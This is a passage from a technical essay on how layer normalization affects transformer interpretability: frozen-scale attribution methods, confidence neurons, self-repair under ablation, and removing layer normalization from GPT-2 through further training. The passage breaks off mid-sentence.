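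Frozen shares always add up correctly, but this doesn't guarantee that they predict the effects of interventions. In the two-dimensional example with components A and B, they wrongly predicted the effect of removing each component. The evidence for RelP therefore has to come from comparisons with real patching.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues made such a comparison on the indirect object task, which uses sentences like Nanda's about John, Mary and the bag. They built 100 pairs of prompts from three templates, swapping the two names' roles within each pair. They estimated the effect of patching attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, then correlated the estimates with the results of activation patching. They did this separately for GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large, Pythia 70M and 410M, Qwen2 0.5B and 7B, and Gemma 2 2B.

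RelP did better across this range, with larger gains on MLP outputs and the residual stream than on attention outputs. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 with attribution patching and 0.956 with RelP. In GPT-2 Small, much of the visible improvement was at the first MLP layer, which acts as a sort of second embedding. Nanda had already found this layer hard to approximate linearly.

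The jump in correlation from 0.006 to 0.956 shows that RelP finds the big effects in a case where plain gradients are useless. But correlation does not reflect an overall error in magnitude, and a few components with very large effects can dominate it. The test also used only short prompts with nearly identical structure.

### How much the normalization rule contributes

RelP changes several steps at once, so this comparison can't show how much the frozen scale contributes. GPT-2's MLPs have no gates, so the half rule can't explain the improvement there, but the activation, attention and LN rules all could. If removing LN from GPT-2 Small doesn't help attribution patching on the residual stream, while RelP helps a great deal, the activation and attention rules probably account for much of the improvement. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two tests used different measures of accuracy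 and further training may have changed the LN-free model in other ways.

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), also freezes the normalization scale and halves gradients at products. Unlike RelP, it lets gradients flow through the attention weights, using a flattened version of the softmax. They tried removing each change from the full method and adding each one alone to plain attribution patching.

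They ran these tests on input tokens. The task was to score each token's importance to the model's answer, for six datasets and five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 to 3 billion parameters. One measure, comprehensiveness, is how much the output falls when the highest-scoring tokens are replaced, so higher is better. The other, sufficiency, is how much it falls when the lowest-scoring tokens are replaced, so lower is better. Comparing their average scores for the 30 combinations of model and dataset gives the following counts:

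| Effect of freezing the scale | Measure | Better | Tied | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the full method | Comprehensiveness | 22 | 2 | 6 |
| Within the full method | Sufficiency | 29 | 0 | 1 |
| Added alone to attribution patching | Comprehensiveness | 16 | 1 | 13 |
| Added alone to attribution patching | Sufficiency | 16 | 1 | 13 |

Freezing the scale clearly helps as part of the full GIM method. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, removing it from GIM cut comprehensiveness for Llama 3.2 1B from 0.69 to 0.36. Added alone, it lowers comprehensiveness about as often as it raises it. It raised the same Llama model's score on BoolQ from 0.18 to 0.50, but lowered Qwen 2.5 3B's score on a hate-speech dataset from 0.53 to 0.18. Within the full method, freezing lowered comprehensiveness in six cases, five of them with that Qwen model. Some of these differences are small compared with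 the spread of the scores, so the counts of gains and losses are a rough guide.

Edin and colleagues conclude that the changes work mainly in combination. A plausible reason is that the errors interact. A gradient doubles at each of the dozens of gated products it passes through, and restoring the signal at every LN may then amplify the error. This test gives little support to the common practice of freezing LN and leaving everything else unchanged.

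Edin and colleagues expect the results to carry over to circuits, because GIM uses the same gradients there. They did not run the ablation on circuits, but they did test the full method on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which scores circuits made of heads and MLP layers. For circuits of different sizes, the benchmark removes everything outside the circuit and measures faithfulness, the share of the full model's performance that remains. One score is the average faithfulness, which can exceed 1 if a circuit leaves out components that make the right answer less likely. GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 0.93 for plain attribution patching. The other score is the average distance from a faithfulness of 1, so lower is better. GIM scored 0.07, hardly different from plain attribution patching's 0.08.

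Arora and colleagues got a similar result with RelP, which averaged 0.08 on the distance score for Llama 3.1 8B, the same as plain attribution patching. RelP did better on arithmetic and the harder set of science questions, worse on the easier set and multiple-choice questions about colours, and tied on indirect objects. So for circuits of whole heads and MLP layers, these rules improve the signs of the estimates more reliably than they improve the match with the full model's behaviour.

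### Frozen rules in neuron circuits

The rules seem to matter more for smaller units. Arora and colleagues applied RelP to single MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, on sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the model must choose between "have" and "has". About 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness and almost enough for completeness, which requires that the behaviour disappear when the circuit is removed. Integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient over several points between two activations, needed more neurons than RelP and ten backward passes instead of one.

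Here too the frozen scale is only one of several changes. But Arora and colleagues handle the approximation sensibly. They use frozen quantities to choose the neurons, then evaluate the circuit in the original model, where every scale responds normally. If freezing had badly misled the search, the circuits should have scored poorly. The check has one gap, because they remove a neuron by replacing its activation with its average, which preserves its average contribution to the length of the stream. A neuron that matters mostly because it adds a steady amount to that length could be left out of the circuit without lowering the score.

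They also used the rules to measure connections between neurons. A gradient from one neuron to another normally includes every route through the MLPs in between. They stopped the gradient at those MLPs as well, to estimate only the direct connection. The resulting circuits were better than those found using every route, and reached more than 80% faithfulness with about a tenth of the candidate edges.

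The choice of rules can change which circuit a researcher finds. Li and Subramani compared RelP, with normalization scales and attention patterns held constant, with a version of attribution patching that uses integrated gradients. On the same examples, the two methods' scores for heads and MLP layers had a rank correlation of 0.36. Their circuits for the same task shared 23% of the components that appeared in either one, but circuits for two different tasks shared 56% when both came from integrated gradients. The methods differ in other ways too, so the disagreement can't all be attributed to the frozen scale. Still, a circuit found with one set of rules should be checked with real interventions before it is taken as the model's circuit.

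### When freezing is sound

A frozen scale predicts an intervention's effect correctly if the intervention leaves the scale unchanged. Small changes are usually tolerable for logit differences, but less so for single logits. When researchers compare two prompts, they can check the change with little extra computation, because the forward passes have already computed both scales. If the scales differ by 1%, freezing is probably fine. If they differ by 30%, the frozen estimate no longer describes the actual model.

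Considerations other than size also matter. Edin and colleagues argue for freezing the scale precisely because it responds. Removing a component usually makes LN amplify what remains, so the damage looks smaller than it would with a frozen scale. They think this compensation hides the component's importance and that freezing the scale reveals it. That is reasonable for finding out what a component contributes, but less so for predicting what the model will do without it, since the compensation really happens.

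*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) freezes normalization scales to get a cleaner measurement of backup heads, which contribute more once other heads are disabled. The disabled heads were name movers, which earlier work on GPT-2 Small had found to copy the right name into the answer. Disabling them also changes later normalization scales, so some of the apparent backup behaviour could have been mere rescaling. When the scales were held at their values from the intact model, the documented backup heads kept 81% of their growth, so their backup behaviour was not mere rescaling. The average growth for other heads went from about zero to slightly negative. With the noise from rescaling removed, the method's score for telling backups from other heads (the area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.941 to 0.983.

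In that case the changing scale was a nuisance, and removing it lost little. Nanda's condition, that the model should not use LN for meaningful computation, is meant to separate such cases from those where freezing the scale removes part of the mechanism. An extreme example is a component that writes only in directions the unembedding maps to zero. Its frozen share of every logit is zero, so DLA assigns it no effect. But it still makes the residual stream longer, so LN shrinks every logit. Suppose two tokens have logits of 10 and 8, and removing the component lowers the scale from 5 to 4. Leaving aside the folded bias, the logits become 12.5 and 10, and the odds in favour of the first token rise from about 7 to 1 to about 12 to 1.

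An analyst may choose to ignore the component's effect on the scale if it is an accident of training. But if the model has learned to use the component to make its predictions less confident, changing the scale is the component's whole function, and an analysis that freezes the scale will miss it. The accuracy of frozen estimates on a handful of tasks doesn't show which case is more common, because most of those tasks measure which answer the model ranks higher rather than its confidence.

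## What models compute through the normalization scale

Researchers added layer normalization to transformers to stabilize training, but some models also compute with the normalization scale. The clearest evidence comes from a few neurons near the end of GPT-2 and several other models. These neurons change the model's confidence while barely affecting the logits directly.

### Confidence neurons

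Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues found one of these neurons by looking at weights in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024). Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so a neuron that keeps large weights is probably useful for something. One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium had the 15th-largest weights in the model. But when Gurnee and colleagues multiplied its output by the unembedding, the effect varied less across the vocabulary than for any other neuron. Only the final LN and the unembedding come after this neuron, so its large weights seemed to serve no purpose.

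They suspected that the neuron worked through the final LN. It writes a large vector in a direction that the unembedding nearly ignores. This lengthens the residual stream, so the final LN divides by a larger number and all the logits shrink. The softmax then spreads the probability more evenly across the tokens, but their ranking hardly changes. Most papers call neurons like this entropy neurons, because entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is.

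For example, suppose a made-up model has a three-number residual stream and a vocabulary of three tokens. The unembedding columns are (3, 3, 0) for "cat", (3, 0, 0) for "dog" and (3, −3, 0) for "cow", so the third coordinate has no direct effect on the logits. A confidence neuron writes (0, 0, 5). As before, we divide by the vector's length instead of $\sigma$ to keep the numbers simple.

| | Without the neuron | With the neuron |
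|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | (4, 4, 2) | (4, 4, 7) |
| Length | 6 | 9 |
| Logits for "cat", "dog", "cow" | 4, 2, 0 | 2.67, 1.33, 0 |
| Probabilities | 86.7%, 11.7%, 1.6% | 75.0%, 19.8%, 5.2% |

Direct logit attribution gives the neuron a score of zero for every token, although the neuron cut the probability of "cat" by almost 12 percentage points. The neuron has the same effect as raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 1.5, which divides all the logits by 1.5.

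The usual training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct token. The neuron raises this loss slightly when the model is right and lowers it much more when the model is confidently wrong. If the correct token is "cat", the loss rises from 0.14 to 0.29, and if it is "cow", the loss falls from 4.14 to 2.95.

To test the idea, Gurnee and colleagues fixed the GPT-2 Medium neuron's activation at various values and compared the effects with those of 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Larger values greatly increased the final scale and the entropy, but the rank of the correct token stayed mostly the same. They also found a neuron one layer earlier that writes in nearly the opposite direction (cosine −0.89) and makes the model more confident. GPT-2 Small had a more extreme pair.

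Gurnee and colleagues cautioned that forcing a neuron to a high value doesn't establish that the model uses it that way on ordinary text. In some cases a higher activation lowered the entropy, so the mechanism may be more complicated. One possible reason is that a neuron's output can cancel part of the residual stream. If the third coordinate in the example had started at −5, adding 5 would have shortened the stream and sharpened the prediction.

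### Separating the two paths

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied the neurons on ordinary text. They note that Katz and Belinkov had observed such neurons before Gurnee and colleagues, but had not linked them to confidence. Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the absolute change in the loss in two ways. They let the final LN recompute its scale to measure the total effect, and kept the scale from the original run to measure the direct effect, so any difference between the two is due to the scale.

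They did this in GPT-2 Small for six confidence neurons and 100 random ones, on 25,600 tokens of web text. The total and direct effects of the random neurons did not differ significantly. For the confidence neurons, the direct effect was much smaller than the total effect, and in some cases only a small fraction of it. This experiment gives stronger evidence than the earlier one because it measures the effects of the neurons' natural activations.

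Stolfo and colleagues calculated the share of a neuron's effect that passes through LN as one minus the ratio of direct to total effect. For confidence neurons, this share was about 80% in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but 30% to 40% in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B. These shares are approximate, since averages of absolute changes don't add up exactly, but the scale carries most of the effect in some models and less than half in others.

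This mechanism requires directions in the residual stream that barely affect the logits. GPT-2 Small's unembedding turns a vector of 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, so it could easily use every direction. Stolfo and colleagues computed its singular values, which measure how strongly it responds to each of 768 perpendicular directions. The values dropped sharply to almost zero at around the 755th, leaving about a dozen directions with hardly any effect on the logits. All six confidence neurons write almost entirely into these directions.

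Stolfo and colleagues suggest that confidence neurons may be more common in models trained with dropout, a method that randomly sets some activations to zero during training. They compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in dropout, and the version trained with it had smaller singular values, especially the lowest ten or so. They did not test whether dropout makes confidence neurons more common.

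Models can also adjust confidence without using the normalization scale. The same paper describes token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. This moves the prediction towards or away from the overall token frequencies, which are a reasonable guess when the model has little other information. DLA can detect these neurons because they act on the logits directly.

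### When confidence neurons activate

The strongest confidence neuron in GPT-2 Small seems to work as a hedge. Stolfo and colleagues capped its activation at its average value and compared the loss on each token before and after. The neuron slightly raised the loss where the model was right and prevented large losses where the model was confidently wrong. In one text, GPT-2 Small wrongly predicted that "Mes" would continue as "Mesotherapy", and the neuron's activation reduced the resulting loss.

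For a more controlled test, the researchers repeated 100 tokens of web text, so that an induction head could predict the second half by copying from the first. GPT-2 Small became much more confident in the second half, and four of the six confidence neurons changed their activation substantially. When the researchers capped the strongest neuron at its average activation from the first half, entropy fell by up to a further 70%. In natural text with repeated phrases, it fell by up to 20%.

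They also showed that induction heads drive this neuron. Forcing one induction head to attend only to the first token reduced the neuron's activation considerably. Doing the same to two more heads brought it close to its level on text without repetition. The circuit therefore has identifiable parts, and its last step changes the normalization scale.

The evidence is less consistent for larger models. Baroni and colleagues removed the three strongest confidence neurons from GPT-2 models of different sizes. These neurons made GPT-2 Small less confident but GPT-2 XL more confident, and the effect in XL was about a tenth as strong. This may be because XL has a less distinct set of ignored directions. Size alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because LLaMA2 7B is larger than GPT-2 XL and its confidence neurons still worked mostly through LN, although this doesn't show how strong their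 effect was. The mechanism depends on LN's division, so it cannot work in an LN-free model.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) examines whether these neurons explain the difference in confidence between chat models and their base models. It selects last-layer neurons with large weights and little direct effect on the logits, and finds mostly the same neurons, with similar weights, before and after post-training. The paper concludes that these neurons can't explain the difference. That seems too strong, because a neuron with unchanged weights can still activate more often or more strongly if earlier layers have changed.

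No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the frozen-scale test on these neurons outside the GPT-2 family, so we don't know how much current large models rely on them.

### Self-repair through the final scale

The scale also changes when researchers intervene on a model, but this change looks more like a side effect than a learned function. Removing a component often changes the output less than its direct effect would suggest. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied this phenomenon, called self-repair, in individual attention heads. They measured it as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

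Later heads and MLPs do some of the repair by changing their outputs. But the final LN can also do it while every other component's output stays the same. Let $S$ and $S'$ be the scale before and after the removal, $\ell$ the correct token's original logit, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ the change in the head's direct effect, measured at the original scale. If nothing but the final LN responds, then

$$\Delta \text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\ell + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

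Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and removing the head makes $S/S'$ equal to 1.02. The first term is +0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31. The change of about 2% in the scale makes this drop 38% smaller than the head's contribution.

The scale usually falls because components that support the same prediction tend to write in similar directions. Rushing and Nanda checked this for a last-layer head in Pythia 160M, using the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. They removed the head's output in three ways:

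| Replacement for the head's output | Share of tokens on which the final scale fell |
|---|---|
| Its output on unrelated text (resample ablation) | 91% |
| Its average output (mean ablation) | 99% |
| Zeros (zero ablation) | 100% |

Pythia's attention and MLP layers run in parallel, so only the final LN comes after a last-layer head, and any repair after ablating that head must come from the LN scale. Zero-ablating another last-layer head sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been supporting that token. An analyst relying on this ablation alone would get the sign of the head's contribution wrong.

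Rushing and Nanda also estimated the size of the effect in models from the Pythia and GPT-2 families and in Llama 7B. For each token, they divided the repair due to LN by the head's direct effect, and they capped the result between 0% and 100% because the raw ratios were often extreme. The average over the heads in a layer was around 30% in many layers. This is a share of the head's direct effect, although the paper's introduction describes it as a share of self-repair. Rushing and Nanda treat the number as a sign that the effect exists rather than a precise measurement.

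### How much this biases ablation studies

The bias matters because researchers often use ablation to decide which components belong in a circuit. LN hides a larger fraction of some heads' contributions than others', so it can change their ranking. Rushing and Nanda are not too worried about circuit discovery, since a few components usually matter far more than the rest and would stand out even at half their true size. Borderline components are more at risk. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation, freezing LN during the ablation, or patching only particular paths.

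More recent work suggests that the final scale is usually a minor part of self-repair. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, removed heads from GPT-2 XL on the indirect object task, where the model must choose "Mary" over "John". They measured every component's contribution at the original scale before and after the removal, and attributed the remaining change in the logit difference to the final LN. With the ten most important heads for retrieving the name set to zero, the repair broke down as follows:

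| Source of repair | Logits restored |
|---|---|
| Copy-suppression heads, which normally lower the logit of the name the model is about to predict | 0.32 |
| All other heads and MLP layers | 0.51 |
| Final normalization | about 0.14 |
| Total | 0.97 |

In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, LN accounted for roughly a seventh of the repair. It never contributed more than 0.21 logits, and it became slightly harmful once they had removed more than about 140 heads. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because that figure has a different denominator and because Gupta and colleagues measured a logit difference, which rescaling affects less.

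Both studies count only the final LN's rescaling as repair by LN. If an earlier LN rescales a later head's input and this changes the head's output, they count the change as repair by the head. *Conditional Co-Ablation* addresses this gap for one circuit. It froze every LN in GPT-2 Small, and the known backup heads still increased their contributions. Also freezing the centring means made little difference.

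Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested three newer models, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, on judging statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for about half of the verdict. When Ahmad and colleagues replaced those neurons' activations with the values they took on the opposite statement, later neurons changed their contributions and partly made up for the loss.

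The final scale explained at most 4.5% of this change in the neurons checked, and in half of the cases it would have changed the contribution in the opposite direction. Some neurons' contributions also changed sign, from against the verdict to in favor of it, which rescaling can't cause because the scale is always positive.

They point out that their result doesn't extend to deletion. A swap replaces one signal with another of similar size, so it doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream. Deletion usually does, and they would still hold the scale fixed as a control when deleting. Activation patching between closely matched prompts should therefore be less affected by this bias than setting components to zero.

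### Networks with normalization as the only nonlinearity

In both confidence neurons and self-repair, the scale multiplies all the logits by a common factor. Normalization can compute more complex functions when it sits between linear layers. In *Re-Examining LayerNorm*, Winsor (2022) studied small networks in which LN was the only nonlinearity. The post reduces LN to dividing a vector by its length and describes two basic operations.

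The first is stretching. If we multiply the horizontal coordinate of every point on a circle of radius 1 by 5 and normalize again, the point (0.6, 0.8) becomes (3, 0.8) and then about (0.97, 0.26), while (−0.6, 0.8) ends up at about (−0.97, 0.26). Most points end up near the left or right end of the circle, so the new horizontal coordinate is nearly just the sign of the original. A network could use this to turn a temperature into "hot" or "cold".

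Folding adds a constant before normalizing. If it adds 2 to the horizontal coordinate, the points (1, 0) and (−1, 0) become (3, 0) and (1, 0), and both normalize to (1, 0). The point between them, (0, 1), becomes (2, 1), which normalizes to about (0.89, 0.45). The two extremes coincide and the middle point stays separate, much as if the network had taken an absolute value. This could separate extreme temperatures from ordinary ones.

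With two such normalizations between linear layers, a network only three neurons wide learned to separate two interlocking spirals. A deeper one learned to classify points on a sphere divided into eight parts, with neighbouring parts in opposite classes. It folded the sphere until a plane could almost separate the classes. Winsor also reports that a network with LN as its activation function can learn to recognize handwritten digits.

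Ni, Guo and colleagues prove in *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization* that a network of linear layers and LNs, with three neurons per layer, can correctly classify any $m$ examples, however they are labeled. The number of LNs it needs grows at most in proportion to $m$.

These results show that normalization can do nontrivial computation, but they are weak evidence about language models. The toy networks had to use normalization because they had no other nonlinearity, whereas a transformer has activation functions that can perform the same computations more directly. The theorem also allows the number of LNs to grow with the data, and GPT-2 Small has only 25.

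### Softmax linear units

An experiment at Anthropic gives some evidence that language models can use an LN to preserve features that another part of the network suppresses. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tried to make MLP neurons easier to interpret. According to the superposition hypothesis, neurons respond to unrelated things because a layer represents more features than it has neurons, by spreading each feature over many of them.

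To discourage such spreading, they replaced the usual activation function with the softmax linear unit (SoLU), which multiplies each entry of a vector by its softmax weight:

$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \odot \text{softmax}(x)$$

A single large activation passes through almost unchanged, so (4, 0, 0, 0) stays at about (4, 0, 0, 0). An activation spread evenly over four neurons, such as (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). This favors representing each feature with a single neuron.

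In preliminary experiments the neurons seemed much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller. Adding an extra LN after the activation function fixed the performance loss. Models of up to about 50 billion parameters then performed like ordinary ones no more than 5% larger or smaller.

Elhage and colleagues had added the LN to keep activations at a sensible size and make training easier. They came to suspect that it also undid part of SoLU's effect. If SoLU shrinks a whole vector to a quarter of its size, LN restores it, because LN gives the same output for $x$ and $x/4$. The denominator of the softmax cancels completely:

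$$\text{LN}\big(x \odot \text{softmax}(x)\big) = \text{LN}\big(x \odot e^{x}\big)$$

A feature spread over many neurons could therefore pass through as a set of small activations, which the extra LN would then restore to full size. The researchers read the activations before this LN, where such a feature would be easy to miss, but the next layer received the enlarged version.

They looked for signs of this by comparing the texts that activated a neuron before and after the LN. One of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After the LN, weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text. Hidden features would produce this result, but the test was informal, covered one neuron in detail, and was not blinded. The LN may have improved performance partly by making training easier, as they originally intended.

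The gain in readability is uncertain too. In blinded tests on models with up to 40 layers, evaluators found a plausible meaning for about 60% of SoLU neurons and 35% of ordinary ones. In the 64-layer model the figures were 42% and 33%. A 16-layer model with the extra LN but no SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models, so the LN may account for some of the gain. Elhage and colleagues later lost confidence in the measure because evaluators saw only the texts that activated a neuron most strongly, so any features hidden in weak activations would not have affected the score.

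## Removing layer normalization from GPT-2 by further training

Freezing the normalization scale during analysis does not change the model, so results computed with the frozen scale can differ from the model's actual behaviour. Researchers can instead replace every normalization scale in the model with a constant, train the model further until it works again, and study the result. Each layer normalization is then a fixed linear map, which folds completely into the neighbouring weights. Heimersheim did this to GPT-2 Small in 2024, and Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to GPT-2 XL with 1.5 billion parameters.

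### Freezing one scale at a time

The replacement for each LN is

$$\text{LN}_{\text{fixed}}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\bar\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta$$

where $\bar\sigma$ is the average scale over many tokens. The centring can stay, because it is already linear.

When Heimersheim replaced all the scales at once, the loss either became undefined or stayed far above 20, even though the scale at any one LN varies little between ordinary tokens. That is much worse than guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, which would give a loss of 10.8.

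The errors probably compound. Suppose the constant at one LN is 10% too small for some token. The next block then reads a vector that is about 10% too long and writes too much to the residual stream. In the original model, the following LN would divide by a larger number and correct part of the error. If that LN is also frozen, the error remains and can grow. Baroni and colleagues also attribute their failed runs to a mismatch between the frozen scales and the actual ones.

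The solution is to freeze the scales gradually and let the model adapt in between. In the version that Baroni and colleagues used, the procedure is roughly as follows:

1. Train the unmodified model for a few steps on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, and keep a running average of the scale at each LN.
2. Freeze the scale before the first layer's MLP at its average. Train for a few steps, do the same in the second layer, and continue to the last.
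3. Go through the layers again and freeze the scales before attention, but only for the queries and keys. The values still go through an ordinary LN.
4. Freeze the scales for the values, with longer gaps between layers.
5. Freeze the final LN.
6. Train for some more steps, then fold the constants into the weights.

GPT-2 Small needs 37 removals, three for each of its 12 layers and one for the final LN. These take place between steps 20 and 104 of a 300-step run, with about half a million tokens per step. GPT-2 XL needs 145 removals, which take place between steps 50 and 722 of an 800-step run.

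Heimersheim left the values until after the queries and keys because they seemed more sensitive. One likely reason is that the softmax limits the damage from a wrong scale in the queries and keys. The wrong scale makes the attention pattern sharper or flatter, but the weights still sum to one. A value vector that is twice as long as it should be adds twice as much as it should to the residual stream. Baroni and colleagues later found that they could freeze the scales for the MLPs, and those for the queries and keys, with no gaps between layers, but always needed gaps for the values. In GPT-2 Large and XL, training also broke down most often at the value stage.

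### First tokens and end-of-text tokens

The first token of a text has a much larger scale than the others, nearly ten times larger in the middle layers of GPT-2 Medium. Dividing by a constant that suits the other tokens would make the first token's normalized vector about ten times too long. Many heads attend heavily to the first token, so the error would spread to the rest of the text.

Heimersheim therefore gave the first position its own constant at every LN. End-of-text tokens, which separate documents, needed the same exception only in the LN for the values. Heimersheim removed these exceptions towards the end of training, layer by layer in one run and from all layers at once in the others. As a result, the finished model has a single constant per LN.

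In one of five reported runs, Heimersheim froze all 36 internal scales at step 50 but kept the exceptions and the final LN for longer. The model recovered, which suggests that the exceptions help, although its loss on OpenWebText never fell below 3.1, compared with 3.0 for the best run. Freezing many scales at once therefore raises the loss but doesn't always prevent the model from recovering.

Baroni and colleagues later found a bug in this scheme, which had not applied the exception for the first position correctly. Fixing it made training smoother, but withdrawing the exception at the end then almost always ruined the model. They added an auxiliary loss that makes the first token less exceptional before its LN is frozen:

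$$L_{\text{aux}} = \lambda\;\text{mean}_i\,(\sigma_i-\hat\sigma)^2$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the scale at position $i$ at the final LN, and $\hat\sigma$ is the average over ordinary tokens, leaving out first tokens, padding and end-of-text tokens. The weight $\lambda$ was between 0.01 and 0.1. The model can lower this loss by making the scales similar at all positions, so that one constant works for all of them. An earlier version of the procedure, which lacked this loss, worked for GPT-2 Small but not for the larger models.

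They also changed how they computed the constants. Heimersheim had measured the averages once, on 16 prompts, but the true scales drift during training, so an old average can cause a large jump when it takes effect. Averages from a single small batch were too noisy. A running average weighted toward recent batches solved both problems, though GPT-2 Large and XL still needed a lot of tuning and occasional restarts from saved checkpoints.

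Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Removal of Normalization in Transformers Enables Stable Training and Efficient Inference*, avoid the layer-by-layer schedule altogether. They replace every LN with a mixture of the ordinary version and a fixed one:

$$g\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma \;+\; (1-g)\,c\,(x-\mu)\odot\tilde\gamma \;+\; \beta$$

The constant $c$ takes the place of $1/\bar\sigma$, and $\tilde\gamma$ is a second set of learned weights that starts as a copy of $\gamma$. All the LNs share one $g$, which falls smoothly from 1 to 0 over 75 steps in GPT-2 Small and 650 in GPT-2 XL. This removes every LN at the same time and needed little tuning. Removing LNs suddenly therefore seems to do more harm than removing many of them together.

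### What removal costs

How much removing LN harms GPT-2's predictions depends on the model used for comparison, because further training on OpenWebText by itself improves predictions on that dataset. In Heimersheim's tests on OpenWebText, the best LN-free model had a loss of 3.000, which was better than the original GPT-2 Small (3.095) but worse than a control model that had the same extra training and kept its LNs (2.966). On the Pile, a more varied collection that includes code and legal documents, the LN-free model (2.900) did worse than both the original (2.856) and the control (2.850).

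The next table compares the LN-free models with fine-tuned controls for all four sizes, using the losses that Kanavalau and colleagues collected. "Stepwise" is the procedure of Baroni and colleagues, and "gradual" is the one with the shared $g$. The filtered Pile leaves out sequences with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, such as tabs and some unusual spaces. The numbers in brackets are differences from the control.

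| Model | Test text | Control | LN-free, stepwise | LN-free, gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | OpenWebText | 3.013 | 3.080 (+0.067) | 3.069 (+0.056) |
| | Pile | 2.851 | 2.885 (+0.034) | 2.833 (−0.018) |
| | Filtered Pile | 2.811 | 2.876 (+0.065) | 2.842 (+0.030) |
| Medium | OpenWebText | 2.739 | 2.764 (+0.025) | 2.772 (+0.033) |
| | Pile | 2.575 | 2.658 (+0.083) | 2.625 (+0.050) |
| | Filtered Pile | 2.572 | 2.635 (+0.063) | 2.619 (+0.047) |
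| Large | OpenWebText | 2.624 | 2.638 (+0.014) | 2.623 (−0.001) |
| | Pile | 2.623 | 2.750 (+0.127) | 2.654 (+0.031) |
| | Filtered Pile | 2.507 | 2.516 (+0.009) | 2.481 (−0.026) |
| XL | OpenWebText | 2.480 | 2.505 (+0.025) | 2.531 (+0.051) |
| | Pile | 2.467 | 130.220 | 2.650 (+0.183) |
| | Filtered Pile | 2.382 | 2.399 (+0.017) | 2.400 (+0.018) |

Apart from one extreme outlier, the differences are small, and neither procedure is consistently better. Removing layer normalization hurts performance more in larger models on the unfiltered Pile, at least with the stepwise procedure, but not on OpenWebText or the filtered Pile.

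For the filtered Pile, Baroni and colleagues report larger increases in loss for the stepwise models, of 0.086, 0.096, 0.081 and 0.025 from Small to XL. These don't match the differences from the controls, probably because the baseline is the original models. Fine-tuning on web text can make a model slightly worse on other text even if it keeps its LNs. On a smaller sample of the filtered Pile, GPT-2 XL scored 2.542 originally, 2.540 as a control and 2.568 without LN, so the choice of baseline hardly matters for that model.

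A loss increase of 0.05 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens falls by about 5%. Using graphs from published scaling laws, which relate loss to model size and training compute, Heimersheim roughly estimated that this is equivalent to shrinking the model from 117 million to 93 million parameters with the same training compute. That drop in performance is significant for a commercial product, and Heimersheim doesn't expect companies to remove LN from their models, but it seems acceptable for research on how language models work.

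Heimersheim also tested the models on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model must choose the right ending for a passage from four options. The best LN-free model got 29.5%, the original 29.6% and the control 30.0%. These scores are not very informative because they are all close to the 25% expected from random guessing.

Longer training doesn't seem to close the gap. One of Heimersheim's LN-free models reached a loss of 3.014 on OpenWebText after 1,000 steps, and another reached 3.010 after 2,450. Controls trained for 1,000 and 2,000 steps reached 2.989 and 2.978, so the gap grew from 0.025 to 0.032. But the longer run used most of its extra steps for a slower removal and trained for only about 400 steps after the last exception was removed, so a much longer run might still catch up. Baroni and colleagues also describe a small but consistent gap in their models.

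The removal takes a modest amount of compute. The stepwise procedure took 1.5 GPU hours for GPT-2 Small and 26 for XL, compared with 1 and 14 for the controls. GPT-2 XL has about 13 times as many parameters as Small but needed less than three times as much text, roughly 400 million tokens instead of 150 million. Baroni and colleagues see this as a sign that removal could work on larger models, but they acknowledge that they have too few data points for a reliable scaling law.

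### A mean loss of 130

Without layer normalization, GPT-2 XL has a mean loss of 130 on the unfiltered Pile because of three sequences out of 10,000. Its median loss is close to the original model's. To raise the mean this far, the three sequences must average a loss of more than 400,000 per token. All three contain tabs, form feeds or other combinations of characters missing from OpenWebText. In one of them, a piece of code, the loss was mostly unremarkable for about 130 tokens, then jumped to about 600,000 at a single token and mostly stayed in the tens or hundreds of thousands after that.

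The final LN makes such numbers practically impossible in an ordinary model. If $z_y$ is the correct token's logit and $V$ the size of the vocabulary, then

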